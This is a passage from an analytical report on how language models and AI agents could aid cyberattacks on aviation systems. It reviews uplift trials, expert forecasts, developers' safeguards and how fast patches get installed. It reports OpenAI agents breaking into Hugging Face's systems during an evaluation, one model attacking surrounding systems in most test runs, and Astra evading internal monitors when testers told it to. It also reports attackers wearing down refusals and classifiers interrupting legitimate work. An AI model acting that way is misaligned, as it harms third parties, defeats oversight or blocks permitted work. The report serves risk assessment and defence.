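Forecasters can also compare the output of several forecast models. ECMWF runs an AI model alongside its main forecasting system, and its *Forecaster User Guide* covers both. Imgrund and colleagues consider this defence insufficient. If a service runs the physics-based model only to confirm a forecast of extreme weather, it will miss a storm that an attacker has hidden. Even when both models run, a disagreement does not prove an attack, since the AI model sometimes forecasts a real storm before the physics-based model does.

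Those objections are sound, but a forecaster can treat a forecast with caution without proving an attack. If two models give different forecasts for a storm on the route, the dispatcher can plan for the worse one and add fuel. The models are not fully independent when they start from the same observations. Errors chosen to distort one model's forecast may still have little effect on the other's, but neither study measured this.

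Flight crews have onboard weather radar, which detects rain and hail ahead without data from the ground. A false forecast of clear skies would not stop it from detecting a thunderstorm. But it does not show fog at the destination or turbulence in clear air. Its range is only a few hundred kilometres, so it can help a crew avoid a storm but cannot help them decide how much fuel to load before departure.

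### Where a language model could help an attacker

Attackers would most likely use a language model for the break-in itself. The attacker at NOAA exploited web applications and reused stolen passwords, and AI agents have since done similar work in tests on simulated company networks. Weather services and their suppliers have similar networks. Arif and colleagues suggest that outside data providers may be less secure than government agencies, which would make them an easier place to start. An intruder who had found the right server could also use a model to understand unfamiliar weather data formats.

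False data that fits its surroundings is harder to produce, because the values have to agree with each other, with the short-range forecast and with neighbouring stations. In Paris, the jumps stood out because they appeared at only one station. A language model could help write software to generate consistent values, but the intruder would still need to control enough sources to keep the false data consistent across them.

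The calculations in the two forecasting studies require specialist knowledge. Imgrund and colleagues think they may be too difficult for typical cybercriminals but feasible for states. Language models might help smaller groups do them, because models are good at explaining research and correcting code. Models would not give these groups access to a satellite's data, which a state that operates weather satellites already has.

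The evidence for this is indirect. Neither forecasting study involved a language model, and neither AISI's ranges nor the four industrial studies included a weather service or station. A useful test would give an agent access to a copy of a weather service's network, let it alter the incoming data, and check whether the false data passed quality control and changed the forecast a meteorologist issued.

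## How much models add for different attackers

The same model may help one attacker a great deal and another hardly at all. To measure this, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Few have done this for hacking, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an aviation system.

### What a fair comparison requires

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers recruit people of similar skill and let chance decide who may use a model. Both groups get the same task and the same time. The simplest measure is then

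uplift = success rate with a model − success rate without one

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled, or more desperate, than those who don't. The group without a model should still be able to search the internet, as a real attacker can. Otherwise the measured benefit of the model will include help that a search engine would have given.

Neither rate in the formula is the model's score when it works alone. A person with a model may do worse than the model alone, for example by rejecting a correct suggestion or giving up too soon. They may also do better, by noticing a mistake and starting again. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports separate scores for experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and models alone.

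Large differences between people make small trials unreliable. A crossover design reduces this problem by having each participant do some tasks with a model and others without, so that people are compared with themselves. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this design to study defenders, in this case freelance software developers repairing security flaws. The researchers calculated that they needed 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect.

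### The RAND trial

The most direct evidence on attackers comes from a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 participants, half of whom could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of linked challenges that make up a complete attack.

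Completion rates in the two groups generally differed too little to rule out chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates on those chains could show little about uplift. They would be low even if a model helped people get halfway.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 novices had AI and 40 did not, and that about half of each group finished. The margin of error on the difference would be

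1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 22 percentage points

With groups of that size, a measured uplift of 18 points would be consistent with a true effect anywhere from a slight handicap to an uplift of 40 points. The trial therefore did not establish whether AI helped novices.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to carry on. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) also found that AI helped novices get started in security contests by giving them a structured orientation. That study compared AI-assisted performance with the results of people who had attempted a national contest, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

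Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant either. The comparison excludes everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, they were probably slow, and their times would make the average gain in speed look smaller than it was.

Refusals also held back the participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those participants, or about one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more further messages to get an answer.

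### The same challenges, three months later

Participants in the RAND trial used the models as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which runs commands itself, using models available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, while the human participants had been given eight hours.

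The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that such attacks are now within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code. This is plausible, but no novices took part in the second study, and a novice might not recognise that a process has hung or know how to fix it.

Even so, the two studies together make a large uplift likely on these challenges. Unaided people almost never completed the harder chains, so if novices running an agent succeeded only half the time, the uplift would be almost 50 percentage points. A trial in which novices operate agents would show how large the uplift is, but the RAND trial took five months, and much better systems were available within three months of its end. Uplift studies will probably continue to lag behind the newest models.

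One agent also saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. At least one result therefore depended on an earlier attempt, and researchers who want comparable scores have to reset the target each time. Real attackers could benefit in the same way when an organisation only partly cleans up after an intrusion.

### Beginners or experts

RAND's estimates suggest that novices gain more than skilled people, but a contest run by the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive, but less skilled teams had weaker results.

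The contest was larger than the trial, but the company did not randomly assign teams to use AI. The less skilled teams that brought agents may have differed from those that did not, for instance by relying on the agent instead of practising. RAND's trial is therefore better evidence about cause and effect, though the difference it found between novices and technical participants could be due to chance.

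Both patterns could be real if models improve people's understanding more than their judgement. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), from the French engineering school EURECOM, studied people doing reverse engineering. With AI, novices understood unfamiliar programs about as well as experts. But experts still had to check the results, and looking for vulnerabilities was the worst use of AI, because false alarms damaged trust and performance. A beginner who cannot recognise a false alarm may spend hours on it. Newer agents that check their own work may raise fewer false alarms.

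### A novice, a criminal group and a state service

A *novice* typically has time and an ordinary computer, but no stolen passwords or specialised equipment, and little idea what to do when something fails. A model can save them months of learning. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026) warns that people with limited expertise can use public AI models for malicious purposes. It describes one freely published AI attack tool that others copied more than 12,000 times before its developer withdrew the code. The number of copies does not measure how many people used the tool or succeeded with it.

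A novice with such a tool could plausibly get into a poorly maintained office network, including one at a small airport. The model would not supply a radio transmitter, an accomplice inside a control centre or the experience to judge whether a false weather reading would fool a forecaster. A novice is also the attacker most likely to be caught, because an agent can carry out an intrusion for someone who doesn't know what traces it leaves.

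A *criminal group* already has money, rented servers and often stolen passwords, so a model mainly saves it labour. According to Castanet's *Criminals using AI to commit ransomware attacks, cybersecurity centre warns*, the Canadian cybersecurity centre has seen ransomware groups use AI to find weaknesses, write malicious software, produce fake images and negotiate with victims. The centre also counted more ransomware incidents each year from 2021 to 2024, but much of that rise came before capable agents existed, so it is poor evidence of what AI adds.

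A success rate may not show the labour that models save. Suppose a group can attack 20 targets a month and breaks into 5 per cent of them, which is one a month. If agents let it attack 100 a month with the same success rate, it breaks into five. The number of victims rises fivefold with no uplift per attempt. Airlines, airports and their suppliers would be among the victims simply because they have office networks and cannot tolerate long outages.

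However, models do not change what makes ransomware profitable. A ransomware group needs a victim that can pay. It gains little from putting a false aircraft position on a radar display, and doing so would draw a large response from police and intelligence agencies.

A *state service* starts with the most resources, including engineers, transmitters, intelligence about its targets and years to prepare. Models may hardly change its success rate against any single target, but they let it work on many targets at once without hiring more specialists. The Canadian centre cites a Microsoft report that a Chinese group used the AI attack tool against hundreds of organisations, several times the number in the GTG-1002 campaign. These organisations were targeted, but not necessarily breached.

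The service still relies on its older methods, such as recruiting insiders and waiting for a mistake, to get access to a military control network or a satellite's data. A model also can't protect a government from retaliation. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, says states know the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not only with cyberattacks.

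### Faster versions of familiar attacks

In February 2026, Axios asked seven former officials and security experts, including Nakasone, what a major AI-enabled attack would look like. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, expected "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics amplified by autonomy" (Axios, *Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). She thought attackers would not need previously unknown flaws, because they could feed false data to automated systems, which would then do harm while working as designed. False weather data poses a similar problem, although she was speaking of AI systems in general.

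Most of what has happened since fits her prediction. On 30 November 2026 the Canadian government disclosed unauthorised activity in its networks that appeared to come from attackers using AI tools. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026) says that many of the techniques and weaknesses used in such attacks are well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them more quickly. The Canadian centre adds that attacks are "not yet fully autonomous", because people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation.

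An attacker's speed alone can decide whether a defence works. Axios cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to others. That was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The 2025 figure covers intrusions with and without AI, so it doesn't measure AI's contribution, but it shows how little time security teams had even before the agents of 2026.

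Other members of the group expected something worse. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that AI could disable backup systems along with the systems they protect. That would be harder to do to a flight than to an office, because a flight's main backups do not share a network with the equipment they replace. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called an attack of unprecedented scale "assured" but could not say whether it would take one year or five. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, thought attackers would concentrate on one industry or a few targets, and named logistics and travel among the possibilities. These are the opinions of experienced people, none of whom offered a way to calculate the odds.

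### An agent its operator cannot control

Nakasone was more worried about an accident. In the newsletter, he describes a non-state group with a second-rate model that loses control of its agents and unintentionally attacks critical infrastructure. The accompanying article instead describes a state that has already broken into food or water systems and causes an outage by mistake. Axios reports that the experts tended to consider accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate attack.

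The version involving a state matters more for aviation. Even when fear of retaliation stops a government from ordering an attack, its agent can still make a mistake inside a network that the government entered only to spy on. But a runaway agent would have no particular reason to produce a believable false picture, so an accident would more probably take a system out of service, which controllers would notice.

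Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, feared that AI would make decision-makers overconfident and more willing to attack. The uplift studies measured whether people completed a task, and none tested whether having a model made them overconfident or more willing to start one. RAND's "onboarding" result comes closest, since motivation may have been part of what novices gained.

Nakasone's fear of lost control is compatible with Easterly's forecast, because she describes the methods attackers will use and he doubts that they will intend every result.

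### The British forecast for 2028

Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, gave a more specific forecast in a June 2026 speech. He said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure, as quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, attributes the judgement to a new NCSC assessment.

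*Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, the defence think tank that hosted the speech, uses "likely" instead of "highly likely" and adds that the exploitation would be "at scale". British intelligence assessments normally use "likely" for probabilities of about 55 to 75 per cent and "highly likely" for 80 to 90 per cent. The quotation is better evidence of what Horne said than the summary.

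Without "at scale", the forecast is easy to fulfil, because attackers could use AI in this way without causing an outage. American agencies reported something very similar in August 2026, when they warned of AI-written scripts aimed at poorly protected Siemens controllers. The forecast is most relevant to aviation where old equipment has known flaws that its owner cannot easily fix, as may be true of some of the FAA's systems.

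In an earlier, broader assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI tools would give more states and other groups the ability to carry out intrusions. It also expected weak security to create more opportunities for capable states and criminals.

### Canada's ranking of threats to aviation

Agencies seldom rank the threats to aviation specifically. The Canadian centre did, and the law firm MLT Aikins summarizes its report in *Cyber Threats To Canada's Aviation Sector* (2026). The centre considers ransomware and other for-profit crime the most likely threat. It is also concerned about attacks through suppliers and about criminals who use AI to impersonate trusted people and obtain passenger data. It expects politically motivated hackers to keep targeting the sector, usually with local and short-lived effects.

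The centre ranks state attacks lower, calling them a low threat in Canada that would become relevant mainly at a time of high geopolitical tension. It expects that a state targeting Canadian aviation would spy rather than disrupt. The centre knows of no deliberate interference with satellite navigation in Canadian airspace, though it notes that such interference has risen abroad. It also warns that an attack on American aviation could affect Canada.

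This ranking is by likelihood in one country. A rare attack by a state could do far more damage than a common one by criminals, and a similar list for the Baltic region would have to put GNSS interference much higher. Horne estimates that hostile states are behind three-quarters of attacks on British infrastructure, which suggests a different order for Britain too, although the estimate covers all infrastructure, not just aviation.

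The Canadian ranking is still informative about uplift. Its top threats involve office networks and deceptive messages, where attackers already use models for much of the work. Satellite interference, where models help least, is among the threats the centre does not consider an immediate concern.

### The evidence for each system

The table grades the public evidence on what a language model contributes to five parts of an attack. *Knowledge* means understanding the target, and *access* means getting into its network. *Physical presence* means having a person or equipment in the right place. *Effect* means making the system fail or give false information, and *recovery* means delaying the return to normal service.

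"Measured" would require comparing how people perform on that system, or a close copy, with and without a model. "Inferred" means the evidence comes from other systems. The grades do not indicate how easy an attack would be.

| Part of an attack | GPS | Air traffic control | Weather data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Radio interference: no public evidence. Control network: inferred from other software and networks | Inferred from other software and networks | Inferred from other software and networks |
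| Access | Contractors' offices: inferred from simulated company networks. Control system: no public evidence | Offices and suppliers: inferred from simulated company networks. Radar processing: no public evidence | Inferred from simulated company networks |
| Physical presence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Effect | No public evidence | Inferred from industrial controllers and operator screens | Stations: inferred from industrial controllers. Forecasts: no public evidence |
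| Recovery | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

No entry qualifies as "measured". RAND measured uplift, but on general computer systems, and the AI weather studies measured an effect without using a language model. Governments may have run secret tests.

The inferences also differ in strength. The inferences about access to office networks are fairly strong, because an airline's mail server is much like any other company's. The inference about knowledge rests partly on the Monterrey case, where Claude recognised an industrial system that the attacker had not asked about. The inference about effects on air traffic control is the weakest, because pilots can tell controllers by radio that a screen is wrong, a check that a factory doesn't have.

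The lack of evidence is less troubling for attacks that require physical presence, because a model cannot carry a transmitter to a site. Recovery deserves more attention because the Canadian centre warns that agents can erase the evidence of an intrusion. Missing logs would make it harder to decide when a system is safe to reconnect, but nobody has published measurements of how much this would delay recovery at an air traffic or weather service.

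Aguirre and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. In a network attack on aviation, the obvious candidate is moving from an office network to the specialised equipment behind it. A trial could give novices, experienced intruders and aviation engineers the same replica of the boundary between the two, and test each group with and without an AI agent.

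## Developers' safeguards and the race to repair flaws

How much a model helps an attacker depends partly on what its developer allows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models for hacking ability and restrict the most dangerous uses. Nobody can enforce such restrictions on open-weight models, the best of which have recently been only months behind the leading closed models. The restrictions therefore give defenders months to repair flaws, but much of the equipment that aviation relies on takes longer to repair.

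### From testing to account bans

Before testing a model, a developer must decide which harms to look for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three cyberattack scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, a major intrusion into the financial system, and disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure.

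The most demanding tests used real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used, well-protected browser and an operating system of the same kind. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours and against the browser in 29. The browser version turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The system card describes no test on a radar, a navigation system or a weather network.

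OpenAI uses such results to assign a risk level, which determines how much protection the model needs. Part of that protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting that makes the model also refuse work with both defensive and offensive uses.

Misuse classifiers are separate programs that check the conversation. A fast one picks out messages about hacking and passes them to a slower one, which compares the answer with OpenAI's rules and can block it. Another kind monitors activity inside the model while it generates an answer, and can hold the answer back until a second check finishes.

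An attacker can also split a harmful project into requests that look harmless individually, perhaps across several accounts. OpenAI therefore monitors accounts over longer periods and may limit, suspend or ban them. Vetted defenders can apply for a version with fewer restrictions, because protecting systems often requires work that the classifiers would block.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

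- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a complete new kind of attack on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company encrypted the model's files, restricted the model's network access, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

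In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives that incident and the early results on Astra as the two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August.

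OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, the first time the company had given that rating to any model. OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. It can release a Critical model if it judges that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and it planned to give more defenders access later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

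The classification is open to some doubt, because Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In Irregular's largest set of tests, which used real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. It is also debatable whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which is reasonable because Astra found unknown flaws in both.

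The new safeguards also have to stop a model from doing harm when no user is malicious, such as causing an outage its operator never intended. In a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause it, but admits that the monitor may miss something or react too late. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to.

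### Anthropic's and Google's rules

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no threshold for hacking ability. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. A model as good at hacking as Astra would not cross any of them through that ability alone.

Anthropic adjusts its restrictions on hacking to each model. It says its safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 resemble those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because all three are far less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5. It limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners in its Project Glasswing programme. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview, describes classifiers for three kinds of activity: work with almost no innocent purpose, work with some innocent uses but a high potential for harm, and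 ordinary dual-use work.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability levels for cyber misuse and describes measures to protect a model's files and limit what users can do with it. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post it has since updated, says it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels in some areas. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

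That criticism applies to all three companies to some degree. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on Astra after advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's chief executive and one other senior official approve its risk reports, though its policy provides for outside review in some cases. Anthropic also declines to promise that it will follow its own recommendations for the industry if its competitors do not. It argues that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument has some merit, but without that promise an airport cannot treat the policy as a guarantee.

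### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI tested refusals with a fixed set of prompts designed to trick a model into helping with an attack. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI chose prompts that had worked on earlier models. But half the prompts came from an automated attacker that was not used in Astra's training, and the test ran without the classifiers.

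A refusal rate for single prompts says little about a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a chance q of getting through, and attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 8.5 per cent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. If a classifier then caught nine in ten of the model's harmful answers, the chance of success would fall to 0.85 per cent per attempt and about 8 per cent over ten attempts. This assumes that the model and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. If the same kind of request gets past both, the classifier adds much less protection.

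Testers have bypassed the safeguards of leading models, including OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI says it has since acted on the weaknesses it found. Four outside firms that tested Astra's safeguards found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. Their result is more convincing because they knew more about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, but OpenAI set the criteria and keeps its full report on the safeguards private.

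When Anthropic's classifiers detect cyber work on Claude Fable 5, they hand the request to the older Opus 4.8. As a result, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports, Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, far below the unrestricted Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the classifiers catch ordinary attempts, but weaker evidence that they catch users who try hard to avoid them, like the Mexican attacker who needed about 40 minutes to get Claude to cooperate.

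Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's classifiers interrupted 42 per cent of tasks on one benchmark before a revision and 5 per cent after it. Resistance to misuse hardly changed, so many of the earlier interruptions probably did little to prevent misuse.

### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a closed model is much less useful once an open-weight model has the same ability, because no laboratory can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out.

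In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged the frontier by four to seven months. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap for AI abilities in general at four to eight months, so open-weight models do not seem to be unusually far behind in hacking.

AISI's estimate of how fast models improve gives an idea of what this lag means. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model that trails by L months handles tasks shorter by a factor of

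2^(L/4.7)

By this calculation, the leading closed model would manage tasks 1.8 times as long as the open-weight model could if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven. That would handicap the open-weight model in a long intrusion but make little difference against a poorly protected server. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the open models cost much less to run.

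A newer evaluation suggests the lag may be longer for the hardest work. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but fell well short of the leading American models. One test measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 failed at the hardest levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

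A gap in scores does not convert directly into months, so this result does not replace the July estimate. If that estimate held for Astra, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027, or later if Kimi K3's weakness is typical. Either way, nobody has observed a lag long enough to support an operator's expectation that restrictions on closed models will keep such abilities from attackers for several years.

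### Finding a flaw and repairing it

Attackers and defenders both start by finding a mistake in a program and establishing whether it matters, so a model that does this well helps both. Defenders have some advantages, because the software's maker has the complete source code, can test openly and can remove the flaw for every customer at once. After the laboratory tests on the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had Astra write reports and repairs, and sent the findings to the organisations that maintain the software.

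However, a repair protects a system only after someone has installed it:

time exposed = time to find the flaw + time to write the repair + time to approve and install it

Language models mostly shorten the time needed to find a flaw and write the repair. For example, if finding a flaw takes 30 days and writing the repair takes 10, a model that cuts both by 90 per cent reduces those 40 days to four. If an office needs another 10 days to test and install the repair, the total falls from 50 days to 14, or by 72 per cent. If a radar needs 300 days for testing and installation, the total falls from 340 days to 304, or by 11 per cent.

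The last step can be slow for infrastructure. The manufacturer of old equipment may have stopped supporting it, so nobody writes the repair. Safety-critical equipment may need new tests and formal approval after even a small software change. Engineers also have to wait for a quiet period, or for a spare to take over, before working on a radar in use. The FAA has blamed old equipment for some of its missing safeguards.

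Publishing a repair can even increase the danger for those who install it late, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Models have become very good at using such information. In one of OpenAI's benchmarks, a model receives a known flaw and its repair and must produce a working attack. Astra got full marks. OpenAI suspects that Astra had memorized some of the older flaws in training, but Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. An office that installs repairs within days is exposed only briefly, but faster discovery could leave equipment that waits most of a year for repairs exposed to publicly known flaws for more of the time.

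Operators in that position can still make the flaw hard to reach, mainly by taking the equipment off the internet and monitoring its connections, as American agencies advised owners of Siemens controllers. These measures leave the flaw in place but require no change to the certified equipment. A model could help by reading old manuals and configuration files to find forgotten connections. Some weaknesses require a change to the signal itself, such as adding authentication to satellite navigation signals, and repairing software faster does little for them.

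### Who gets the restricted models

OpenAI accepts applications to Daybreak from organisations and individuals, so an airline or airport could apply. It checks applicants' identity and requires individual members to use stronger account security for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI began with a limited set of organisations for Astra and does not name them in the system card, so outsiders cannot tell whether any runs an airport or an air traffic control system. Anthropic has a similar route, the Cyber Verification Program, for users whose legitimate work triggers its classifiers.

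Members can do much more with Astra than ordinary users can. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable under ordinary access, and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these demonstrations to decide which repairs are urgent. For authorised attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent.

Restricting access to the best model gives defenders time to repair flaws. If the makers of widely used software can search their code with it for several months before attackers have anything comparable, they can remove many of the flaws attackers would have found. Small operators benefit too, because they install the same repaired software. This works best where repairs spread quickly, as with browsers.

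The objection is that small operators need more than repairs made by others. No software maker will examine a regional airport's passwords, forgotten servers and links to contractors. The airport may also have no one who can apply for a vetted programme or use the tools it offers. With ordinary access, the safeguards may hinder even its defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

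Hugging Face may have had this difficulty in July. As Mowshowitz understood the reports, the company tried to respond to the intrusion with the ordinary commercial version of Claude and had not applied for an exemption. He blames the company for not applying. But if an AI company did not arrange access before an emergency, a small airport is unlikely to have done so.

Opening the programmes to everyone who defends a network would also make it more likely that an attacker could take over a member's account. If each member had a 1 per cent chance a year of losing control of its account, the chance of at least one member doing so in a year would be about 39 per cent with 50 members and more than 99 per cent with 500. Admitting small organisations with weak security would probably raise the risk per member as well.

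In aviation, the companies that make radars, navigation equipment and the software airports share have the strongest case for early access, because only they can repair their products. A small airport can find weak passwords and exposed machines with ordinary tools and models. It would gain more from an outside team with vetted access, employed by a government agency or industry body, than from an account its staff have no time to use.

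### Legal duties

Developers' policies are largely voluntary, but some laws now apply too. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Anthropic documents its compliance with this law separately from its own policy.

The California law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The loss of one large airliner could exceed the casualty threshold. But for cyberattacks, the definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it fits an out-of-control agent better than a criminal who uses a model as an assistant.

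Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Like the Californian law, it leaves developers to work out most of the safeguards.

Since February 2026, EU rules known as Part-IS have required airlines and air traffic control providers to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration ordered certain airports and airlines in 2023 to plan how they would separate networks, control access, monitor systems and install security updates. The FAA must follow federal security standards, so auditors could count the safeguards it lacked. None of these rules entitles an operator to use a restricted model.
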